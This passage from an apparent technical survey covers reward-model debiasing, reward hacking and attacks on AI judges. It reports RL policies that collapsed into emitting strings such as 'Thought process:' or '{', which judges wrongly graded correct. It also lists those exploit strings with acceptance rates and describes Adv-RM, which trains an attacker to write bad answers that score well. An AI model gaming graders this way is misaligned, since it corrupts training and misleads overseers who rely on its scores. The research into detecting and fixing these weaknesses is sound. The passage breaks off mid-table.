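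Crome's training data contained no typos or code comments, but accuracy on the altered pairs of reWordBench improved. The 9-billion-parameter comparer reached 72.7%, 8.0 points above RRM, and the scorer reached 69.8%, 4.1 points above RRM. Part of the gain is a general improvement, since accuracy on the original pairs rose too. But the gap between original and altered pairs also narrowed, from about 18 points with RRM to 15.1 for the comparer and 15.7 for the scorer. This suggests that the benefit extends to kinds of perturbation the reward model hadn't trained on. Crome also picked better answers than RRM in best-of-n selection.

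Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs fell by only about half a point, to 74.0%, for both the comparer and the scorer. Some of that loss could be desirable, since UltraFeedback's labels may reward superficial cues.

### Four kinds of tied pair

Srivastava and colleagues also trained versions of Crome with different ties:

- Two answers to the same question go under an unrelated question, as in the main method.
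- Gemini rewrites the rejected answer so that its content matches the chosen one but its style stays the same, and the two tie under the original question.
- An answer ties with its own paraphrase.
- The unrelated-question and matched-content ties each make up half of the tied pairs.

All four did better on average than rewritten pairs with no ties. Unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench and the best result on hard chat, while matched content did best on reWordBench.

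Matched-content ties most directly address the weakness in RRM's ties. Both answers are on topic, so a reward model that gives a length bonus only to on-topic answers will get these pairs wrong. The better reWordBench results with matched-content ties fit this explanation, since the altered answers there are also on topic. However, the tie label is true only if the rewrite succeeds. If the rewritten answer keeps one of its original mistakes, the reward model learns that the mistake doesn't matter. Srivastava's team inspected examples and found the match imperfect. Pairing the answers with an unrelated question avoids this problem because it requires no rewriting beyond what Crome already does.

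Paraphrase ties have the same problem, because a paraphrase can accidentally change content. They also cover only the kinds of variation that a paraphrasing model produces.

### How much comes from the rewriting model's knowledge

Gemini 2.0 Flash encodes more knowledge than a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and training on its rewrites transfers some of that knowledge. For example, a pair in which one answer says that greenhouse gases trap heat and the other says that they brighten the sky trains the reward model on that fact as well as on preferring accurate answers in general. Crome's large gains in reasoning and safety could come from facts learned from thousands of such pairs. RRM only reshuffles existing answers, so comparing it with Crome doesn't separate the benefit of one-attribute edits from the benefit of Gemini's knowledge.

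The researchers' reply is a test with a weaker rewriter, Gemma-3-27B-IT. The table shows the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter comparer.

| Method | RewardBench average | Hard chat | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 63.4% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| Crome with Gemma-3-27B-IT | 85.2% | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| Crome with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.8% | 72.3% | 72.7% |

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that Crome's strength may come from its causal method and not only from the rewriter's knowledge. The result partly supports this, since Crome still beats RRM on average and on the altered pairs. But a large part of the gain depends on the quality of the rewriter, because Crome's lead over RRM falls from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench, and on hard chat Crome now scores below RRM.

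Some of the remaining lead may also come from knowledge taught by Gemma-3-27B-IT, which is three times the size of the reward model. A better control would still use Gemini to write better or worse answers, but without the one-attribute rule. If the reward model improved just as much, the rule would be unnecessary. Another option is to have the 9-billion-parameter model write the edits itself, which would remove the stronger teacher.

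### Planting a flattering phrase

When developers know which cue they want to remove, they can label it in each pair and train the reward model to ignore it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, do this with a small classifier. The classifier looks at the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers and guesses the cue label, for example which answer is longer. The reward model trains to predict preferences while making this guess harder. The quantity it has to reduce is the average over pairs of

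ln q(bᵢ | Hᵢ) − average over j of ln q(bⱼ | Hᵢ).

Here Hᵢ is the difference in representations for pair i, bᵢ is the pair's cue label, and q is the probability the classifier gives to a label. If the two labels are equally common, the quantity is 1.10 when the classifier gives the right label a probability of 90%, and zero when it can only guess. This paper also prints its term with the wrong sign, which would train the reward model to reveal the cue.

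To test the method on flattery, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the start of some answers in HelpSteer3, contaminating up to 80% of the training data. They then trained a standard reward model and a corrected one. At test time, they added the phrase only to rejected answers. The table shows accuracy without and with the phrase on the rejected answer, grouped by how often the phrase appeared on the chosen answer in training.

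| Planted phrases on the chosen answer | Standard | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% → 90.7% | 88.0% → 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% → 85.3% | 86.2% → 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% → 79.7% | 87.2% → 86.2% |

When the phrase went with preferred answers in training, adding it to wrong answers lowered the standard model's accuracy by 6.7 points and the corrected model's by only 1.0, which is the method's goal. In the middle row, the phrase carried no information about which answer was better, so a model that ignored it would have about the same accuracy with and without it. But the corrected model gained 4.1 points when the rejected answer contained the phrase, which suggests that it was penalising the phrase, though sampling noise could explain some of the gain. Still, a test on flattering wrong answers can't distinguish a reward model that ignores flattery from one that penalises it. The testers would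 also have to add the phrase to good answers, since the user is sometimes right.

A small share of biased pairs can strongly bias a reward model. In a separate experiment on formatting, Li and colleagues added pairs in which a bold answer beat an otherwise identical plain one. These pairs made up only 0.7% of the training data, but the standard reward model preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time. The corrected model preferred it 51.2% of the time, close to the ideal of 50%.

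Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, used the same flattering phrase on factual questions in which the user suggests an answer. In training, the phrase usually accompanied correct answers. At test time they varied this link, down to a setting in which the phrase usually accompanied wrong answers. They learned a representation in two parts, one that varies with the phrase and one that doesn't, and trained the reward model on the second part alone. Its worst accuracy across all settings was 63%, against 47% for a standard model, 49% for random scores and 54% for an earlier correction. The correction helped, but 63% is low for choosing between two answers. The reward models were also small networks built on BERT, a language model from 2018, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a modern reward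 model.

The same paper considers what developers could do without a label for the cue. Under certain assumptions, comparing many annotators can isolate the features that all of them value and exclude cues that only some favour. If every annotator likes long answers, however, the comparison cannot separate length from quality.

Yang and colleagues' method does not use labels for the cue. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen training answers and 20% of rejected ones. They classify this as flattery, although it is closer to a stock opening. In the test, chosen and rejected answers each had a 30% chance of containing the phrase. Training on this data instead of clean data lowered average accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and 1.7 points for theirs. On four other datasets, accuracy fell by 5.8 and 1.1 points, respectively.

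The 11.4-point fall is larger than the phrase alone would explain. If each answer received the phrase independently, exactly one of the two would have it in 42% of pairs. A reward model that always followed the phrase would be right in half of those pairs, down from 70.6%, so its overall accuracy would fall by about 9 points. The planted phrase must therefore also have made the model worse at judging the rest of the answer, probably because an easy cue had already explained most of the labels.

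### When correcting one cue strengthens another

In all these experiments, the researchers tested for the cue they had planted. Lamparth and colleagues argued in May 2026 that such tests can miss a side effect they call reward bias substitution. Superficial features are correlated, so if a developer removes the reward for one, optimisation can push the policy further towards another, even though the reward model's weight on the second hasn't changed.

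A small example shows how. Suppose that the starting policy's answers vary in length and in stated confidence, that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is ρ. The reward model's score is a × length + c × confidence. At the optimum of KL-penalised training, the averages move by

length: (a + ρc)/β and confidence: (c + ρa)/β.

Let a and c both be 1, and let ρ be −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedging. Average length and average confidence then both rise by 0.5/β. A perfect correction for length sets a to zero and leaves c at 1. Average length now falls by 0.5/β, but average confidence rises by 1/β, twice as much as before, because the reward for length no longer offsets part of the increase.

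If ρ were +0.5, the same correction would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.5/β to 1/β. The outcome depends on how the features go together in the starting policy's answers, which a fixed set of test pairs doesn't show. The proof in Lamparth and colleagues' paper uses this fact. It keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the starting policy. Four different policies then give four outcomes:

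- The answers improve and no other superficial feature moves.
- The answers improve but another superficial feature moves as well.
- Another feature moves and the answers don't improve, which is bias substitution.
- No other feature moves but the answers get worse, because the correction removed something useful.

Every score on the test set is the same in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to measure both quality and the other features in the policy's answers, with and without the correction.

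### Evidence for bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the policy changed as follows:

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
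| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

It is less clear that misplaced confidence explains the loss of accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The penalty may have left the policy too little room to work out or recall the answer, which would be an ordinary case of overcorrecting for length. The definition of bias substitution doesn't separate these explanations, because it requires another superficial feature to change and quality not to improve, but doesn't require the first to cause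 the second. The penalty was also fixed, not based on an estimate of how much the reward model overvalued length. At 8 points per 100 tokens, cutting 34 tokens raises the reward by 2.7 points, which is large at their β of 0.02.

The team also retested two published corrections on five reward models. The first, which subtracts the average effect of length from each score, cut the typical correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. That figure pools answers to different prompts, however, while best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction left four of the five models favouring shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference in either direction. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, and one model's best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6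 points. The second correction, from *One Bias After Another*, still improved results for four of the five. These tests show that a correction can pass a test on one distribution and fail on another. They track only length, so they don't show whether pressure moves to a different cue.

A third piece of evidence concerns flattery. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, but in the training experiment the policy did not give in to users significantly more or less often.

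The evidence for the gap in testing is stronger than the evidence for the size of the problem. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. Five showed a fall in quality in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared when Lamparth's team retested them. Twelve measured an improvement in the policy's answers but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of a policy's answers.

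### What a correction for several cues would need

Li and colleagues tried correcting two cues together, length and flattery, using a separate classifier for each. The table shows the results when the planted phrase was on the chosen answer 70% of the time. Lower correlation with length and higher accuracy on flattering wrong answers are better.

| Data contaminated | Correction | Correlation with length | Accuracy on flattering wrong answers |
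|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 0.48 | 82.6% |
| 40% | One cue only | 0.42 (length) | 88.6% (flattery) |
| 40% | Both cues | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| 80% | None | 0.47 | 79.7% |
| 80% | One cue only | 0.41 (length) | 86.2% (flattery) |
| 80% | Both cues | 0.42 | 85.1% |

The joint correction improved both measures, but by less than a correction aimed at one cue. With 40% contamination, it kept only 30% of the gain on flattering wrong answers. Its overall accuracy on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, was the highest in both settings, so the compromise may be worthwhile. The experiment doesn't show whether fixing one cue made the other worse (substitution), because Li and colleagues report no flattery result for the model corrected only for length and no length result for the one corrected only for flattery.

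The cues also have to vary independently in the training data. If short answers are nearly always confident, no loss function can reliably separate a preference for brevity from a preference for confidence. Developers would have to add short answers that hedge and long ones that don't. The number of combinations doubles with each cue, so five yes-or-no cues produce 32. Crome avoids having to cover these combinations by varying quality instead, but its results on RewardBench and reWordBench come from fixed test sets and can't rule out the substitution of one cue for another either.

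Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction on the outputs of at least two policies from different model families, using best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning. Testers should track at least length, confidence and flattery alongside answer quality. They should also report any change in the overall scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving β. Passing these tests would not rule out problems with features that weren't tracked.

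A policy whose answers become more accurate should also become more confident, but this strict standard would count the rise in confidence as a side effect. Testers therefore need to compare confidence with correctness, as the length experiment did, and not just check whether average confidence has changed.

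## Teaching AI judges to reject empty answers

Crome needs a language model that can make an answer slightly better or worse. An empty answer, such as a lone colon, is much easier to produce because it is wrong for every question. Many AI judges accept such answers, even though they should be easy to reject.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (first posted in July 2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues studied judges that are given the correct answer. The judge reads a question, this reference answer and the policy's response, then outputs YES if the response's final answer matches the reference and NO otherwise. The policy gets a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Developers use such judges when a simple program can't compare the answers, for example because the correct answer is a sentence.

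The problem appeared while a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was training on 30,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as its judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of all its responses correct.

This run had a KL penalty, but its coefficient β was only 0.01. Ignoring the run's rescaling of rewards, an extra reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by e^100 at the theoretical optimum. The penalty also protects much less against "Thought process:" than against gibberish, because "Thought process:" is an ordinary way to begin a solution. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a similar collapse in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, with a judge they had trained for mathematics. Their policy learned to send the judge a single "{"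 or long stretches of meaningless text.

### How often judges accepted nothing

Zhao and colleagues tested ten responses that contain no answer. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five test sets, two on general subjects and three on mathematics. A judge should reject all ten responses, so the false positive rate is the share of questions on which it accepts the response.

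The judges date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. General-Verifier and Omni-Judge are language models trained specifically to check answers.

| Judge | Average | Highest | Response and test set with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
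| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", general subjects |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |

The averages hide large differences between test sets. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.7% on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and 28.2% on the much harder AIME problems. OpenAI's o1 showed the reverse, with 17.6% on GSM8K and 0.4% on AIME. A developer who checked either judge on only one of these sets could easily have missed the problem.

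Blocking the ten responses by rule wouldn't solve the problem either, because similar phrases also work. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar to the three English phrases, then tried six of them on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer to 50.0% of GSM8K questions, and even accepted "mental process" for 16.1%.

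### Judge size, written reasoning and the question

Larger judges did not reliably have lower false positive rates. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, but its verdicts barely agreed with people's. The rate was high at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, lower at 7 and 14 billion, and high again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the large models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, so the response hardly affects the verdict. If so, hiding the question should reduce false positives. They tested this, and also tested a common way to improve judges: having the judge reason in writing five times and taking the majority verdict. The table shows average false positive rates.

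| Test set | 72B: standard | 72B: reasoning and vote | 72B: no question | 7B: standard | 7B: reasoning and vote | 7B: no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General subjects | 51.4% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 23.9% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 81.0% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 51.6% | 6.1% |
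| AIME | 54.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Hiding the question almost eliminated the errors on mathematics, which supports the self-solving explanation. On NaturalReasoning, the 72-billion-parameter judge still accepted half of the empty responses, so those errors must have another cause. Hiding the question also works only when answers can be compared without context. Zhao and colleagues recommend it for mathematics but warn that general questions often need the problem statement.

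This result may also explain why findings on judge size conflict. Huang and colleagues found that larger judges were generally safer, and that Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty symbols only 0.4% of the time. But their prompt for general-purpose judges omitted the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. Larger judges therefore seem to be more vulnerable mainly when they have a problem to solve.

Reasoning and voting helped in some cases and did great harm in others. The test combined the two, so it doesn't show which was responsible. Voting can't be relied on, though, because it reduces errors only when each verdict is more likely to be right than wrong. If five independent verdicts are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time, but if each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Verdicts from the same judge also aren't independent, and voting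 can't correct a mistake that the judge makes on every draw.

### Judges released in 2026

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested newer judges on 471 mathematics problems with 14 strings that contain no answer. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted the other twelve. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of problems but "{" on 84.7%. With the same prompt, the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" on 86% and "{" on 69%.

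The newer models are much better at rejecting the stock opener, though one of them still has a serious flaw that a test of openers alone would miss. The prompt also matters a great deal. Lyu and colleagues left the question out of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues did the same in one test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" on only 12.1% of MATH problems. The two studies used different problems and prompt wording. A false positive rate depends on both the judge and its prompt, so neither study's figures can be applied to another setup.

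Empty answers can also be long. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), some attempts at a mathematical proof only repeated the prompt for tens of thousands of characters. Two Gemini judges scored one of these attempts 0, but a Nemotron judge gave it a 7 on all five draws and described a complete proof that wasn't there. Averaging the draws didn't help, so the researchers counted only the Gemini 3.1 score whenever Nemotron gave the highest of the three scores and they differed by at least four points. This rule applied to 53 of 7,199 graded attempts.

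### Training on 20,000 first sentences

Zhao and colleagues' remedy starts from an existing dataset of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a YES or NO label. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had supplied the labels. They added new examples in four steps:

1. Draw 20,000 questions at random from the dataset.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each.
3. Keep only the first sentence of the solution.
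4. Label it NO.

A typical first sentence announces the task, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average", followed by a few words from the question. The researchers checked that none of the ten test responses appeared in the training data. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples to predict the label, and called the resulting models Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B.

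The method avoids the cost of having people check the new labels, but some may be wrong because the first sentence of a solution to an easy question can already contain the answer.

### What the added examples contributed

An earlier judge that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model on the original 160,000 examples alone is a fairer baseline for Master-RM-7B than GPT-4o or an untrained Qwen model. Comparing Master-RM-7B with either of those would give the added sentences too much credit. The table compares these models. Kappa measures agreement with human verdicts, and VerifyBench is a public test of judges that compare responses with a reference answer.

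| Judge | Average false positives | Highest | Kappa with people | VerifyBench accuracy | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Trained on the original 160,000 | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 94.5% | 84.4% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 95.2% | 86.8% |

Ordinary judging examples had already cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1% before the first sentences were added, although a different prompt may explain part of this drop. This is surprising because the model that labelled those examples accepts empty responses 66.8% of the time. The likely reason is that the dataset is mostly full solutions, so its labels rarely reflect that weakness.

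Almost all of the baseline's remaining errors were on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions. Its acceptance rate never exceeded 0.5% on the other four test sets. On NaturalReasoning, the added sentences reduced the average acceptance rate from 5.2% to 0.7%. Acceptance of "Thought process:" fell from 10.9% to 2.0%, and of a colon from 11.0% to 2.9%. Master-RM-32B still accepted an average of 3.6% of empty responses to NaturalReasoning questions. It has no baseline of its own size, so its results don't show how much the added sentences helped.

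Training on ordinary judging examples doesn't always help a judge reject empty answers. When Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on labelled answers, its accuracy rose, but so did its acceptance of empty symbols, from 23.6% to 29.5%. One difference is that their judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, while Zhao and colleagues' judges output only YES or NO. In Huang and colleagues' tests, xVerify, which gives its verdict directly, almost never accepted an empty symbol, while General-Verifier and Omni-Judge, which write before deciding, were much easier to fool. These are only a few models, and they differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that training better protects judges that answer directly.

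Adding 20,000 examples labelled NO could also teach a judge to reject too much. To check this, Zhao and colleagues compared its verdicts on 2,500 ordinary responses with GPT-4o's, and on 500 of them with the majority verdict of five of the paper's authors. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If half of all verdicts are YES, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.90 means two judges agree on 95% of responses. Master-RM-7B had a kappa of 0.91 with GPT-4o and 0.90 with people, while the baseline had 0.91 with both. The added sentences evidently did little harm to ordinary judging. But kappa doesn't separate wrong rejections from wrong acceptances, and these responses were mostly full solutions. Short correct answers would be a harder test, because they look more like the sentences the judge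 has learned to reject.

### How far the training transfers

The ten test responses were absent from the training data, but some closely resemble it. "Let's solve this problem step by step." has the same purpose as a training sentence that begins "To solve the problem, we need to". Blank spaces and colons look less like the training sentences, so the improvement on them is better evidence of transfer. None of the ten responses contains a final answer, so a judge that has learned to check for one will reject them all.

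A judge that only checks whether a response states an answer will accept a fluent wrong solution. To reject it, the judge has to compare the answer with the reference. The two VerifyBench tests come closer to measuring this skill. Training on the added sentences lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on the standard test and raised it by 1.9 points on the hard one, which is little sign that the training helps with ordinary wrong answers. It also gave little protection against a wider search for empty or near-empty responses. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found strings that fooled Master-RM-7B and its baseline about equally often, on 2% to 11% of problems.

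A false positive rate of a few percent may be low enough to prevent a collapse. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a small policy to produce empty answers at controlled rates, then trained it against seven judges. In all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the string with the highest product of how often the policy wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. In the main runs, no string took hold if, before training, it was expected to earn fewer than 1.92 rewards in a step of 256 responses. The policy reaches that level by writing a phrase in 0.8% of its responses if the judge accepts the phrase 90.9% of the time, but would need to write it in 26% of them if the judge accepts it 2.9% of the time.

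This threshold comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so it is only a rough guide. In three other runs, a second string that started below it, at 0.89 to 1.46 expected rewards, later replaced the string that the policy exploited first. Lyu and colleagues also found that a string becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. The remaining errors would therefore matter most on questions so hard that the policy almost never earns a reward with a correct answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that Zhao and colleagues tested their remedy only on fixed responses. Zhao and colleagues didn't use a Master-RM to train a policy, which could have learned to write wrong answers that such a judge accepts.

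## Training an attacker to find bad answers that score well

Borrowed answers, rewrites and stock openers all start from a developer's idea of a bad answer. A reward model may also have weaknesses that nobody has thought of. Adv-RM, which Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology posted in April 2025, trains a language model to look for them. Reinforcement learning trains this attacker to write bad answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers then add those answers to the reward model's training data as rejected answers.

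The main difficulty is telling which answers are bad, because a high score from the reward model under attack, called the target, could mean that an answer is good or that it exploits an error. Asking people to judge every answer during training would be slow and expensive, so Adv-RM treats a low score from a second reward model as a sign that an answer is bad.

### The attacker's reward

Let R₁ be the target's score and R₂ the second model's score, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simplest plan is to look for answers on which the two scores differ most, while keeping R₁ above a threshold T(x), the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's answers to prompt x.

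But two reward models can disagree about how good a good answer is. To steer the attacker towards answers that are actually bad, Bukharin and colleagues give the second model's score a larger weight, λ. The attacker's reward for an answer is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T(x), and R₁ − C otherwise.

The experiments used λ values of 8, 10 and 12. The constant C is a penalty that should make any answer below the threshold worth less than any answer above it. The paper's appendix sets C to −25, which would add 25 points instead of subtracting them, so the intended value is presumably +25.

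The following scores are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose T(x) is 0.2, λ is 10 and C is 25, and the attacker writes four answers to one prompt.

| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Very good answer | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Fluent answer with gibberish in the middle | 0.6 | −2.0 | 2.6 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
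| Pure nonsense | −1.5 | −3.0 | 1.5 | 28.5 | −26.5 |

With equal weights, the very good answer would earn the most reward, because the target scores it much higher than the second model does. With λ at 10, the answer with gibberish in the middle earns far more than the very good one. Without the threshold, pure nonsense would earn the most, even though the target gives it a low score.

The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trains with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Here the other three rewards average −10.5, so the answer with gibberish gets an advantage of 31.1 and becomes more likely.

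### Filtering the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues collect the answers that the attacker writes throughout its training, and keep those for which R₁ is above T(x) and the weighted difference R₁ − λR₂ has a z-score above 1.96. The z-score is how many standard deviations the difference is above its average for the starting policy's answers. If the differences for those answers followed a bell curve, only 2.5% of them would have a z-score above 1.96.

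Suppose the two models' scores on ordinary answers have a correlation of 0.8. The weighted difference then has a standard deviation of about 9.2, and the answer with gibberish gets a z-score of 20.6/9.2, or 2.2, so the filter keeps it. If the second model had scored it −1.5, the z-score would be 1.7 and the filter would remove it.

With λ this large, the target's score hardly affects the weighted difference, which in this example has a correlation of −0.998 with the second model's score. The filter is therefore close to a simpler rule that keeps answers the target scores above average and the second model scores in its bottom 2.5%.

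### Why disagreement finds bad answers but makes a poor penalty

Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs tend to agree on answers like those in the data. On unfamiliar text, the data constrain them less, so their scores can differ more. Since the starting policy already writes reasonable answers, text very unlike its own is usually worse. A large disagreement therefore suggests that an answer is unfamiliar and probably bad.

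Small disagreements between reward models are much less informative about an answer's quality than large ones. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on labels from a gold reward model and measured how their disagreement correlated with the gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 on the starting policy's answers and −0.70 on the attacker's, so disagreement explained about 0.25% of the variation in quality in the first set and 49% in the second. The target's scores were similar in both sets, so they don't explain the difference.

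The paper uses the same symbol for the plain gap between two scores and for the weighted difference, so it is unclear which one these correlations describe. The plain gap seems more likely, because the weighted difference is nearly the second model's score with its sign reversed. If the correlation of −0.05 were for the weighted difference, the second model could hardly rank ordinary answers.

Some developers subtract the reward models' disagreement from the reward during ordinary policy training, to discourage answers whose scores are uncertain. At a correlation of −0.05, this penalty lowers the scores of good and bad answers about equally and mostly adds noise. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a similar result from Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that the estimated uncertainty of reward models was only weakly related to their errors.

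But a policy's answers grow less like the starting model's during training. If they become unfamiliar, disagreement may become informative just when a penalty is needed. The correlations show that penalizing disagreement is of little use early in training, but not whether it helps later.

### Which of the two models is wrong

When reward models disagree about which answer is better, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao et al., 2026) selected the pairs of answers on which ten reward models disagreed most and had Claude Sonnet 4 choose the better answer in each pair. The reward models agreed with Claude's choices 50% of the time on average, but individual models ranged from 25% to 92%.

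Adv-RM assumes that the second model's scores are correct. If the second model is the weaker of the two, the attacker can get a high reward by writing good answers that the second model wrongly scores low. Retraining would then teach the target to give those answers low scores too.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) avoids this assumption by using disagreement to choose comparisons for people to label. One policy writes an answer, and a second policy sees it and writes an alternative that makes a group of preference models disagree as much as possible. The first policy learns to write answers that make this difficult. In small experiments with a synthetic judge in place of people, training both policies produced more comparisons on which the models disagreed strongly and the group's verdict was wrong. Someone has to label each comparison, whereas Adv-RM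 labels its attacks automatically.

### Attacks on small reward models

Bukharin and colleagues first tested the attacker in a synthetic setting, where they could check every answer against a gold reward. They used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to relabel a preference dataset, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels. The two differed only in the random order of the training data.

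By the standard measure, an attack succeeds if the target scores the attack answer higher than another answer but the gold reward scores it lower. The strict measure requires the target to score the attack answer above the starting policy's average while the gold reward puts it at least 1.96 standard deviations below that average. The table shows success rates on 128 prompts that the attacker hadn't trained on.

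| Source of the attack answer | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Synonym swaps (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Policy trained for too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Rewriting in another style (StyleAdv) | 0% | 0% |
| Borrowed answers, as in RRM | 0% | 0% |

Adv-RM generated four answers per prompt and submitted the one with the largest weighted difference, without using the gold reward. The synonym and style attacks often failed because small wording changes rarely make a good answer bad.

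The policy in the third row was trained against the target for 150 steps, three times as many as gave the best results. Most of its answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The answers Adv-RM finds are much worse, which makes them easy to label but also means they may not resemble the milder faults that appear early in reward hacking.

In an ablation on the training prompts, the strict success rate was 92.9% for the full method, 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% without the unequal weights and 0% without the threshold. The paper doesn't make clear whether these parts were removed one at a time or cumulatively. Either way, the last figure fits the example above, in which an attacker without a threshold does best by writing nonsense that both models reject.

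### Attacks on three large reward models

The researchers then attacked three reward models that had scored well on RewardBench. For each target, they used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the second model, or an unnamed in-house model when Nemotron was itself the target. Four people compared about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them. Two AI judges, DeepSeek-R1 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compared pairs for 128 prompts.

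| Target | Success according to people | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
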